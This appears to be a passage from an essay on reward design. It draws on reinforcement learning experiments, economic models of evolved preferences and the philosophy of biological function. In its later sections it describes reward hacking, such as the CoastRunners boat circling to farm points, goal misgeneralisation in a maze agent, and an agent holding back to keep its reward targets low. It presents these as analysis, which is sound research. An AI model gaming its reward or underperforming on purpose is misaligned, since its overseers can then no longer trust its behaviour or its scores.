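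| Length of life in steps | Reward for eating a worm | Reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In lives of medium length, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time afterwards to make the learning worthwhile, so the designer does best with an agent that avoids fish, even though the designer values fish most. In longer lives, the penalty for eating worms stops the agent from eating its bait. When Sorg allowed only rewards that kept the designer's order of preference, fishing became worthwhile only in lives of about 40,000 steps or more.

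Reversing the designer's preferences gained little in the middle range. The best reward had a large advantage only after 26,000 steps, when it again ranked fish above worms. But even a small gain shows that we can't tell a good reward from a bad one by checking whether it agrees with its author's preferences.

### What this means for authorship

The definition of r* does not depend on who or what searches for it. Singh and colleagues developed the definition with evolution in mind, and Sorg later applied it to designers. Sorg and colleagues remark that evolution plays the role of the designer in natural agents.

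A reward can therefore differ from its author's goal and still be well chosen. A monkey rewarded only by the birth of offspring would go years without any guidance about what to eat. (Economists have made a similar argument in terms of the information an individual lacks.) Human designers have the same reason to use proxies. The *DEEPRUBRIC* method, for example, rewards an agent's use of search, although presumably nobody wants searches for their own sake.

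A better test of a reward's author is whether another available reward would have led the same agent, in the same environments, to achieve more of the target. Human designers often fail this test. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave a version of the hungry-thirsty task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students. In a one-hour session, they chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. For 53% of the rewards they submitted, the behaviour that earned the most reward was not the intended one in at least some layouts.

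One participant reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Their reward function gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. An agent maximizes this reward by staying at the water and drinking forever. It collects 0.3 at most steps, whereas a trip to the food would risk −1 for every step after it became thirsty again. In the reward function that Singh and colleagues found, being hungry but not thirsty gives −0.01, so an agent that stays at the water keeps losing a little reward. Most participants chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% noted that an agent adds up its rewards over time.

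Booth and colleagues also found that a good reward for one learner may be a poor one for another. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did with them, first with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. In another test, they used four learning algorithms to compare 107 rewards that participants had written. For two of the algorithms, the best reward was the goal itself, which gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. These agents had a million steps to learn, compared with 75,000 in the original experiment. The result therefore fits the view that proxies matter less to more capable learners with more time. It also means designers shouldn't assume they need a proxy. Nearly all the participants added something to the plain goal, although every available algorithm could have learned from it.

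### A known target and a complete search

The method for finding r* requires a fitness function that is known and stays fixed. Designers are worse placed than natural selection to meet the first requirement, because selection doesn't need a description of fitness. Sorg assumes that designers know their own preferences but concedes that they often don't. Someone who builds a self-driving car may penalise crashes and reward arrival, then find that the car drives on the hard shoulder because nobody thought to penalise that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this difficulty with an agent that optimises a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly. The car's designer would have rewarded the target itself if they could have specified it, whereas Singh and colleagues knew exactly what they wanted and chose the thirst penalty because it worked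 better.

Natural selection does worse on the requirement that fitness stay fixed. A monkey's liking for a rare fruit may help it less as more of its neighbours acquire the same liking, so the fitness of a reward can depend on the rewards of others. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, each agent lives alone and the same F is used to score every life, though some simulations of evolving rewards don't score agents centrally. Designers change their minds too, but they can keep a target fixed for the length of a project.

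The method also requires trying every reward in R. Even with one life per reward, the hungry-thirsty search would take 3,240 × 75,000 steps, or 243 million. Those rewards contain just four numbers each, and a reward with ten numbers, each with nine possible values, would have about 3.5 billion versions. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that needs less computation and adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's life. Designers can try every reward only when the agent and its world are small. By comparison, Booth's participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards each.

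Selection has had far more trials than any designer, since every animal's life counts as a trial, but its search is further from complete. It can act only on the variants that mutation supplies, and many of these differ little from what the population already has. If animals in Sorg's fishing world came to live for 26,000 steps instead of 25,000, the best reward would switch from a strong liking for worms and dislike of fish to the opposite. A complete search would find the new reward immediately. A population that changed by small mutations might have to pass through mixed likings that do worse than either, and could remain stuck with the old reward.

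Even a complete search can find only the best reward in R. *Reward function design*, an Alignment Forum essay about rewards for advanced AI, compares a set with no good options to a snake pit, where a more sophisticated way of choosing doesn't help. It argues that designers may need trial and error to set the strengths of an agent's drives, but that they first need theoretical progress to find a set that contains good rewards. In the worm experiment, Singh and colleagues included novelty among the candidate rewards because they expected it to help, so the search only had to find its weight. Without novelty, the bird would probably have done best with no reward at all, wandering at random and eating about 60 worms.

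## Economic models that treat nature as a designer of preferences

The owner of a firm wants profit but can't watch the manager all day. The manager knows far more about the daily business, and only he knows how hard he works. The owner sees the profits, which also depend on luck, and writes a contract that ties the manager's pay to them. Economists call the owner the principal, the manager the agent, and the difficulty of writing a good contract the principal-agent problem.

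Some economists apply the same principal-agent model to natural selection. Selection is the principal, an individual animal is the agent, and the contract is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the animal prefers it. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, credit the analogy to Ken Binmore's 1994 work. The utility function serves as the reward function, but the economists' agents mostly form beliefs and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, whereas the simulated birds and foragers in the optimal reward experiments learned by trial and error.

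The analogy with employment is loose, because an employer has to take a worker's wants as given and pay for a change in behaviour, whereas the principal in these models sets the wants themselves. The principal also has information that would help the agent, such as that fruit is good for monkeys, but can't pass it on.

### Why an animal wants food as well as offspring

An animal reproduces too rarely to learn much about what to eat from its number of offspring, and Robson and Robalino illustrate the disadvantage of learning this way with a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. Suppose an individual tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more offspring, choosing at random after a tie. It will settle on the worse option, B, a third of the time, and its final choice will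 yield 14/9 offspring on average, or about 1.56. An individual with an inborn preference for A averages 5/3, or about 1.67. If every generation faced this choice, the lineage with the inborn preference would double its numbers relative to the experimenters in about ten generations.

In the preliminary draft *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) divide the relevant information between selection and the individual, as in the hungry-thirsty experiment. Selection supplies the liking for food, and the individual finds out where the food is. Rayo and Robson also consider two simpler schemes, which they think are unrealistic. In the first, an animal already knows everything its ancestors' history could teach, so it needs no reward except offspring. In the second, the animal's utility function picks out the right act for every local circumstance, so the animal is an automaton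 that doesn't need to draw conclusions from what it sees. People seem to fall between the two. For example, they apparently like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems without knowing anything about immunity.

Here is an illustration of their simplest case, with invented numbers. A forager has to decide how many hours a day to spend looking for fruit. The best number varies with the season, and fitness falls with the square of the distance between that number and the hours the forager actually spends, x. The ancestral record points to s = 6 hours, and the forager's own observations point to t = 2. Both are imperfect guides, with error variances of 1 and 3. The best estimate weights each guide by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, so the ancestral record gets a weight of

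λ = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

and the best choice is

x* = λs + (1 − λ)t = 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 hours

A forager that cared only about fitness and knew only t would choose 2 hours. Rayo and Robson show that a utility function of this form makes it choose 5 instead:

utility = fitness − [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

With a multiplier of 3, the forager now dislikes straying from six hours, and it chooses five hours because (x − 2)² + 3(x − 6)² is smallest at x = 5. It doesn't need to know why six hours used to be a good number.

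The added term grows when the ancestral record is more reliable than the individual's own information, and it vanishes when the individual's information is perfect. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because the hiker has to cross so many of them, yet hikers worry more about polar bears. An inborn fear can safely keep hikers away from polar bears, since there are few good reasons to approach one. Hikers have many good reasons to cross rivers, so they need to judge each crossing for themselves.

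The utility function in this model makes an individual willing to give up some expected offspring for food. In the ancestral environment, that willingness led to the choice with the highest fitness, because the individual's own estimate of fitness left out information in the record. Rayo and Robson concede that the same willingness may no longer maximize fitness, especially now that people have contraception.

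### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Rayo and Robson's forager lacks information but reasons perfectly with what it has. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, drop the assumption of perfect reasoning. Their agent accepts or refuses an option, such as a meal, and each choice gives it some probability of surviving to reproduce. It estimates both probabilities from noisy clues, applying the same rule to every clue even though some are more reliable than others. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1, and accepting the option adds a bonus, y, whatever happens afterwards. The agent accepts if y plus its estimate of how much accepting raises the probability of surviving to reproduce is above zero.

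If the agent's estimates are sound, the best bonus is zero. The agent would eat because it understood that eating helps it reproduce, without needing to like food. If its estimates are unsound, the best bonus makes the agent indifferent exactly when the true expected gain is zero.

Suppose, to take invented numbers again, that

true expected gain = 0.1 + 0.5 × estimated gain

The true gain is zero when the agent's estimate is −0.2, so the best bonus for eating is 0.2. This bonus helps even if the agent usually overrates food, as it would if its estimate were usually about 0.6, where the true gain is 0.4. The bonus changes the agent's choice only when the decision is close, and in those cases the agent underrates food. The strength of a liking is therefore a poor guide to how valuable a thing is, and even to how badly animals misjudge it on average.

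Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection wouldn't simply improve an animal's beliefs, because a mutation can easily make the animal like carrots a little more, whereas an inborn understanding of vitamin A would take an enormous number of coordinated changes. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than derive it. They do show that a bonus usually remains useful even with the best single rule for interpreting clues.

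They explain temptation in the same way. A hunter can judge fairly well whether a hunt is too dangerous this week, but can learn little about the risk of famine from a few good years. Selection should therefore leave the decision to hunt largely to the hunter's judgement and influence the decision to eat more strongly. A stronger liking for steak would encourage both hunting and eating. A moderate liking, combined with displeasure at leaving a steak uneaten, gives extra encouragement only when the steak is already there. This would explain why people put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner, and why a dieter who is certain to resist dessert may still prefer not to see it.

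Samuelson and Swinkels also ask why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. An inborn fear is most useful when people would otherwise learn about a danger too late. For example, each crossing of a swamp might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and be otherwise uneventful, while a mushroom might kill 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and make the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once, but survivors learn to avoid that kind of mushroom. Someone who crosses the swamp every day learns nothing from the safe crossings and has about a 31% chance of dying within a year.

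### Happiness on a limited scale

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model happiness as a tool for ranking actions and argue that the best version of it measures success in relative terms. They start from two limits on the brain, which they set out in a 2005 draft. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, which they set at 1 and 0, and individuals can't tell two actions apart if the happiness they expect from each is too similar.

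Suppose a forager finds an average of 10 fruits a day by searching carefully and 9 by searching carelessly. Luck makes the daily count vary, with a standard deviation of 2. These numbers are also invented.

If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, careful searching would promise only 0.01 more happiness than careless searching, and the forager might not notice. Now let happiness jump from 0 to 1 at a harvest of 10. Careful searching reaches the mark on 50% of days and careless searching on about 31%, so the difference grows to 0.19. Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is the best scheme under their assumptions:

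happiness = 1 if the harvest is at least ŷ, and 0 otherwise

As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, the best reference point ŷ approaches the harvest that the best action would produce on average.

The reference point has to move with conditions. If the trees become so full that careful searching yields 20 fruits and careless searching 19, both will almost always pass a mark of 10, and the forager will again notice no difference. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, good and bad fortune persist from one period to the next and some shocks affect the whole group. The best reference point is then

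ŷ = own last harvest + (group's average now − group's average last time)

Suppose a forager found 12 fruits yesterday, while the group's average has risen from 10 to 13. The reference point is 15, so a harvest of 14 is disappointing, although it beats both yesterday's harvest and the group's average. If the forager and the group harvest the same amounts the next day, the reference point falls to 14 and the forager is satisfied. The forager has got used to its neighbours' success as well as its own. Rayo and Becker compare this with a firm that pays workers based on their performance relative to colleagues, which cancels out the effect of a bad year for everyone.

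An all-or-nothing model of happiness is too crude. Rayo and Becker get smooth S-shaped curves when they assume that extreme happiness strains the body. Robson and Robalino describe a more gradual model, in which an individual can tell two outcomes apart only if one of several thresholds lies between them. Mistakes are rarest when the thresholds divide the outcomes into equally likely ranges. With nine thresholds, the individual then picks the worse of two outcomes 5% of the time. The thresholds get close to these positions if, whenever an outcome falls between two of them, both move slightly towards it. In a simulation of this rule, average utility rose sharply after a permanent improvement in outcomes but later sank back to its old level.

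Some direct evidence supports limits of this kind. Neurons in the brain's pleasure centres respond more strongly as electrical stimulation increases, but only up to a point. People also get used to good and bad fortune, which fits the theory, although the theory was developed to explain that fact.

### Why California disappoints

In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be happier. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which is how the result feels. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (2011), Robson and Samuelson argue that a gap between the two could raise fitness.

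Their model extends Rayo and Becker's to two choices in a row, such as moving to California and then deciding how to live there. If each stage brings 10 units of fitness on average when the person chooses well, a total of 20 counts as success before the move. If the first stage brings 14, the reference point has to rise to 24 to guide the second choice, because the person has already gained 14 and can expect 10 more. If the second stage then brings only 8, the total of 22 feels like failure, even though it exceeds the original reference point of 20.

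The reverse can also happen. If the first stage brings only 6, the reference point drops to 16. A second stage worth 12 then brings the total to 18, which feels like success even though it would have looked like failure beforehand. The model therefore predicts that, on average, people who expect great happiness will feel less happy than they expected, and people who expect misery will feel better than they expected. It doesn't predict a general tendency to overestimate happiness.

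This arrangement works only if the individual fails to foresee it. Robson and Samuelson give an example in which a person chooses an investment x between 0 and 1. In one version, the investment costs x² in each of two stages and brings a benefit of 2x in the second. The best investment is 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. A person who foresees the moving reference point will realise that the cost won't affect how they feel later, because the reference point will adjust to it. They will therefore invest the maximum of 1 and gain nothing.

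Robson and Samuelson conclude that choosing by experienced utility could only lower fitness, though they add that people have no duty to maximise their fitness. Their model is one possible explanation of the Californian result. Another is that a question about California makes people think about the weather and forget everything else that affects their lives.

### Vromen's criticism and the modellers' defence

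The philosopher Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises papers that Arthur Robson published between 1996 and 2002. Vromen grants for the sake of argument that the best-performing type eventually wins, but he objects that Robson offers no evidence about the contest. In one of Robson's models, ancestral humans choose repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. In another, individuals with utility functions compete against automata whose genes dictate every choice. Vromen sees no reason to think that our ancestors faced such gambles or competed against such automata.

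Vromen also argues that Robson assumes too much intelligence. Robson holds that preferences evolved before rational thought, yet the individuals in his gambling model keep a running total of how much better one gamble has done than the other. Vromen imagines a creature with no such memory, which repeats its last choice if the result was satisfying and otherwise switches. It could have the same utility function and still switch between the gambles forever. The objection is strong because the model then explains the success of a utility function only in combination with an ability that may have come later.

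Vromen also finds the phrase "Nature dictates" ambiguous. Robson introduces such language as shorthand for which individuals come to dominate a population, but later uses it to mean that genes determine behaviour directly. Vromen says genes never do this, because they act by influencing how a brain develops. He thinks Robson overlooks a third kind of creature, which has many specialised mechanisms for particular tasks, such as finding a mate or detecting cheats. Such a creature's wants and beliefs may be too entangled to fit a model in which selection supplies the wants and the individual supplies the beliefs. Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions could still be right.

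The modellers defend treating nature as a designer on the ground that they describe only where evolution ends up. Rayo and Robson call their principal a metaphor for the long-run outcome of a process that they do not model. According to Robson and Samuelson, the metaphor requires that individuals inherit their utility functions, that the fitness of each function not depend on which others are common, and that mutation supply enough variety. Selection then raises average fitness until the best function dominates. Rayo and Becker add that a population evolving by small changes can get stuck at a solution that is better than all nearby alternatives but not the best overall. They show that this can't happen in their own problem, because only the best solution is better than all nearby alternatives.

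This defence works against Nesse's objection to describing organisms as if somebody had designed them, because the modellers could restate every result without mentioning a designer. It doesn't work against Vromen's objection that Robson made up which types took part in the process and what they could already do, because the outcome depends on both. Later models are less open to this objection in some respects. Samuelson and Swinkels, for instance, start by assuming poor reasoning, but they too choose the problem and the possible utility functions themselves.

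### What the end state leaves out

The models hold the environment fixed while selection shapes preferences, so they can't describe how preferences lag behind a changing environment. Rayo and Becker say that their theory applies to modern people only insofar as adaptations from hunter-gatherer times persist. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which made sense when starvation was more likely. A model of the end state can identify the best utility function for the old conditions and the best one for the new, but not how far a population has moved from one to the other.

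The models also leave out historical accident, which matters even if selection reaches the best possible behaviour. Rayo and Robson note that more than one utility function can produce the same choices. Their forager would spend five hours looking for fruit under the function given above, and also under others that express the same trade-off differently. Selection can't favour one function over another if both lead to identical behaviour with no difference in fitness, so which one evolves depends on history. The models therefore explain what an animal does better than they explain exactly what it finds rewarding.

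Finally, the four models here assume a single principal. Robson and Samuelson treat a utility function as a single inherited feature that defines an individual. But selection on infants and selection on mothers can favour different responses to an infant's cry, and no single measure of fitness captures both. Economists have models in which one agent answers to several principals with conflicting aims. These four leave out that conflict, so they also leave out any reward that is a compromise or a stalemate between genes.

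### The same constraints on a human designer

A person who trains an artificial agent is more like the principal in these models than an employer is, because the trainer can shape what the agent pursues. The proofs also don't depend on whether the principal has foresight. Whether a result carries over to the trainer therefore depends on whether the trainer faces the same constraints as the principal.

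Rayo and Robson's result applies only when the principal can't pass on what it knows, and human designers often can. If a medical chatbot recommends too high a dose, its designers can put the correct limit in its instructions instead of building in a dislike of large numbers. The result still applies to knowledge that designers can't put into words. An experienced doctor, for example, can sense that an answer is wrong and rate it accordingly, even when nobody can write down the rule.

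Samuelson and Swinkels's result holds for any agent with faulty beliefs. But the bonus a designer should choose depends on the agent's errors in close cases, and those errors change as the agent improves. In the earlier example, the best bonus for eating was 0.2. If the agent's estimates became accurate, the best bonus would be zero, and an agent that kept the old bonus would accept meals that lowered its chance of success by as much as 0.19.

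Computers can represent a wide range of numbers, so a designer can often make a small difference noticeable by multiplying the reward, which Rayo and Becker's limits rule out for a brain. But the limits also apply when the reward comes from human judges. If judges score answers from 1 to 5 and a model improves until nearly every answer gets a 5, the scores no longer separate good answers from excellent ones. The designer then needs a stricter standard or a comparison between answers. Some methods for training language models compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

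Moving the standard creates the problem that Robson and Samuelson identified. A worker who expects a good year to raise next year's target has a reason to hold back, and an artificial agent that could predict changes in its reward might have one too. Rayo and Becker suggest a partial remedy in their discussion of habits. If the reference point depends on what the agent could have achieved in the circumstances, rather than what it did achieve, the agent gains nothing by holding back. But the designer then needs a good estimate of what the agent could have done, which becomes harder to make as the agent's abilities outgrow the designer's.

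## What to call it when a reward leads behaviour astray

An engineer types 5 where the plan says −5, and a medical chatbot starts earning points for wrong doses. A hungry walker drinks a can of diet cola, enjoys the sweetness and gets almost no energy from it. In both cases the reward has come apart from its target. "Misspecified" is clearly the right word for the engineer's reward, but a short argument concludes that it is the wrong word for the walker's:

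1. A reward is misspecified only if it departs from a specification that is distinct from the reward as written.
2. Natural selection has no such specification.
3. An evolved reward therefore can't be misspecified, though it can be costly or ill-suited to new conditions.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise explains why the engineer's 5 is an error, since 5 wouldn't be wrong if nobody had planned or wanted anything about doses. The specification doesn't have to be written down, because a reward can also depart from a clear intention. Some people call any reward with bad results "misspecified", but that usage doesn't distinguish a mistake in copying a good plan from a reward that was good until conditions changed, and the two need different remedies.

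The premise about natural selection is easier to dispute. Selection has no plans or wishes, but fitness, or the function a trait had for an animal's ancestors, might count as a specification.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't something that selection aims at. In his example, a breeder keeps 100 moths and likes light ones. Colour depends on a gene with a light variant and a dark variant, and each moth carries two copies. At the start, 120 of the 200 copies are light. The breeder breeds all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies, the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones:

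fitness of the light variant = 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45

fitness of the dark variant = 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted light moths. It would be odd to say he wanted high fitness, because any variant he favoured would have had higher fitness. Fitness is calculated the same way when birds do the culling by eating the moths they can see. In England, light peppered moths were better hidden until factory soot blackened the trees. Dark moths then became common, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection favoured particular colours at particular times and had no single goal throughout.

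Sotala is right that the specification is missing. When a programmer gives a backgammon program 1 point for a win, that rule exists before the first game and stays the same while the program's tactics change. Nothing in the moths' environment corresponds to that rule. But Sotala also describes the traits under selection as in an important sense random, which makes the changes of colour sound more arbitrary than they were. In each period, the colour that spread was the one whose carriers left more descendants. Fitness can therefore still be the target of an evolved reward in the limited sense that it explains which rewards spread, though it doesn't describe what any reward should be like.

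### Function and error

The other candidate is a trait's function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, both pumping and thumping become more common, but only pumping helps. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), he says there is selection for a trait if and only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. There is selection of thumping, because it becomes more common along with pumping, but no selection for it. Similarly, if monkeys that like sugar get sticky fingers from ripe fruit, selection for the liking would also spread sticky fingers.

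Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy full of balls, in which each colour comes in one size. Shaking the toy makes the small green balls fall through holes to the bottom, while the big red ones stay at the top. Every ball at the bottom is green, but the toy sorts by size, because the holes would let through a small ball of any colour.

Several philosophers use selection to explain what a trait is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Wright meant the formula to cover tools as well as organs, but it also counts some effects that aren't functions. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but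 letting current through isn't the grip's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied function more closely to selection. In Neander's version, a part's function is whatever that type of part did for an organism's ancestors that made selection favour the genes for it.

A part can have such a function without being able to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin. The gland is malfunctioning, because secreting melatonin is still its function, as that is what earlier pineal glands did. A history of selection therefore provides a standard of failure even though nobody intended anything. This standard is descriptive, so it implies that the gland is failing at its function but not that anyone ought to repair it.

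Some philosophers deny that biology needs this standard. Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. By that definition, a heart that can't circulate enough blood lacks the function rather than malfunctioning. Paul Davies argued that if pumping is what makes something a heart, then a lump of muscle that can't pump isn't a heart, and so isn't a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers that we can identify hearts partly by their structure. That seems right, since a surgeon can recognise a heart that has stopped.

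If we accept the standard, an evolved reward has something similar to a specification, but it depends on the reward's history, because selection can't favour a trait for doing something that no instance of it has ever done. The first animal born with a liking for some new taste has no ancestors with that liking, so on Neander's definition its liking has no function yet and can't fail at one. An engineer's reward, by contrast, can be wrong before anything has learned from it, and can stay in use for years without once producing what the engineer wanted.

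A trait's function can also change as selection changes, whereas a designer's written specification stays the same until somebody rewrites it. The ancestors of penguins used their wings to fly, but few people would say that a penguin's flipper fails at flying. Some philosophers therefore define a trait's function by recent selection only. On their view, if a liking for sugar stopped helping people reproduce for long enough, providing energy would no longer be its function, and it would have no function left to fail at.

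Natural selection provides a standard for judging an evolved reward, but that standard is based on what the reward has already done. When an evolved reward falls short of that standard, we can say that it malfunctions or fails to perform its function. We can keep "misspecified" for a reward that departs from what somebody wanted.

### The frog and the speck

This answer assumes that we can tell what a trait's function is, which a much-discussed example about frogs suggests is difficult. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. In a pond, most of these are flies, which frogs eat, but a frog will also snap at a pellet from a BB gun. That is a mistake if the function of snapping is to catch flies, or food, but not if it is to catch small, dark, moving things. The same problem arises for the diet cola, because the walker's liking could have been for energy, which the cola lacks, or for sweetness,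 which it has.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that selection can't settle such questions. Where all the specks are flies, a frog that snaps at specks eats as well as one that snaps at flies, so their success doesn't show which trait was selected for. The answer depends on what would have happened if some specks had not been flies. Fodor compares this with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The ones that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind. If the plants with short roots sold better, she would breed those.

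Fodor can think of only two things that could determine which trait was selected for: a mind's intentions, or laws about which traits win. Natural selection has no mind, and he doubts that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything around it. Being green helps an animal on a green background, unless it also hides the animal from its mates. He is left with minds, so he thinks a trait can be selected for only in cases like the grandmother's, where a mind does the selecting.

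The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed with Fodor in an exchange that Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007) reproduces. They argued about spandrels, the spaces left over between arches, which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had used as an image for by-products of evolution. Dennett pointed out that a by-product must be a by-product of something. Fodor agreed that spandrels come with an architect's arches, but asked whether the distinction between product and by-product still holds without an architect.

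Sober shows that it can. He is replying to a later version of the argument, which Fodor made in a book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. He begins by pointing out that there are laws of gravity even though the pull of gravity on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else. Biology has comparable generalisations, such as Ronald Fisher's account of sex ratios. Suppose that 60 males and 40 females have 120 offspring between them. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 2 offspring and the females 3. If mating is random and raising a son takes as many resources as raising a daughter, there will be selection for producing daughters. This would hold for any population of that kind, including ones that have never existed.

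Sober's other reply is more important here. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying each alone. They also accept that there is a fact about which of two correlated traits causes animals to reproduce more. That fact is all Sober means by selection for a trait, so they have granted what they set out to deny. Biologists can find out which trait is responsible in the same way, for example by disabling one of two genes that always occur together. Sober's definition is standard and the theory of functions needs nothing stronger, although Fodor could complain that Sober wins by definition.

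Sober's test separates causes from by-products like thumping, but it doesn't identify which cause in a chain is the function, so it only partly helps with the frog. Frogs would starve if an experimenter replaced all the flies in their pond with pellets, but they would thrive if she replaced the flies with other edible insects of the same size and colour. So catching food helped their ancestors, and it didn't matter that the food was flies. But the ancestors caught the food by snapping at specks, so snapping at specks was also a cause of their success, one step earlier in the same chain.

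Neander chooses the early step. Selection can't have favoured a frog's visual system for responding to nutrition, because nothing in that system does, so its signal must mean something like "small, dark and moving". The frog can still make mistakes on this view. One with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Millikan looks at the later step and asks what the systems that use the signal needed to do their jobs, which for the frog's stomach is food. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing.

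However, doubts about what selection favoured are local, and most of nature's purposes are definite within fairly narrow bounds, as Millikan (2021) argues against Dennett in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. Nobody thinks, for example, that the frog snaps for exercise. We also don't need to choose one step of the chain to describe a failed reward. The walker's tongue responded to sweetness as tongues always have, but the energy that used to follow didn't arrive. That description is complete, and it locates the failure more precisely than calling the whole episode an error.

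### The candidate words

Several words for failure are in use, and they apply to different points between the target and the behaviour.

*Misspecification*, also called *outer misalignment* in AI safety, is a gap between the reward as written and what its author intended. *Inner misalignment* arises later, when an agent learns to pursue something other than what its reward favours. Lauro Langosco and colleagues wanted a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes and rewarded it for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right-hand corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

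These two terms cause confusion when people apply them to evolution. Contraception corresponds to outer misalignment, because pleasure in sex is part of our reward function and the gap is between that reward and the target, fitness. Some writers on AI call it inner misalignment because they treat fitness as the signal that trained us and our desires as what we learned, but no person receives fitness as a reward. A closer human parallel to the mouse is someone who comes to value money because it buys pleasant things, and keeps hoarding it after it no longer buys any.

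*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a designed reward in a way its designers did not want. It describes what the agent does, whereas misspecification describes the reward. They often occur together, but a misspecified reward may do no harm if the agent never finds the loophole.

*Mismatch* occurs when the conditions change and the reward does not. The word is used most often for evolved traits, but designed rewards can go out of date too. A medical rubric that was right when doctors wrote it may reward bad advice after new research changes the recommended dose.

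A *malfunction* is a failure of the machinery, such as taste receptors that stop responding to sugar, or a judge that crashes during a training run and returns a score of 0 for every answer. If the cola drinker's tongue and brain work properly, there is no malfunction. Their liking for the drink brings in no energy because the drink contains none.

A *trade-off* is a harm that comes with a reward even in the conditions that shaped the reward. The pleasure of sweet fruit may lead monkeys onto thin branches, and some will fall. Selection can still favour that pleasure if the extra food outweighs the falls. If monkeys liked fruit less, fewer would fall, but they would also get less food.

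A *false alarm* is a particular kind of trade-off, and Nesse has given it a useful analysis that he calls the smoke detector principle. People put up with smoke detectors that go off when they burn toast, because a detector that never did so would also miss some real fires. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, C the cost of fleeing, and H the harm that fleeing would prevent. Fleeing is worthwhile on average when

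p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit and a snakebite lowers it by 200. The animal does best to run whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 200. If a certain kind of rustle has a 1 in 50 chance of being a snake, then on average 49 out of 50 flights will be needless. Over 50 such rustles, an animal that always runs loses 50 units, and one that never runs loses 200 on average. Each needless flight is a mistake about that rustle, but the tendency to flee is working well.

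The principle implies that we can't judge a reward or punisher even from a long run of bad outcomes, but not that every common fear is well set. Anyone who uses it needs some idea of p, C and H, which are mostly guesses for ancestral dangers.

### Five cases

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire and hit other boats, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

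In this table, a cost to the genes means only fewer expected copies in later generations.

| Case | Most accurate name | Cost to the genes | Cost to the reward's designer | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calorie-free sweetener** | Mismatch | Small, unless food is scarce | No designer | Small or none for someone avoiding calories |
| **Contraception** | Mismatch | Usually fewer descendants | No designer | None for someone who doesn't want a child now |
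| **Opioid addiction** | Mismatch, perhaps with malfunction | Often early death or fewer children | No designer | Often severe by the person's own standards |
| **Needless fear** | False alarm | None on average, if the alarm is well set | No designer | A fright and some lost time |
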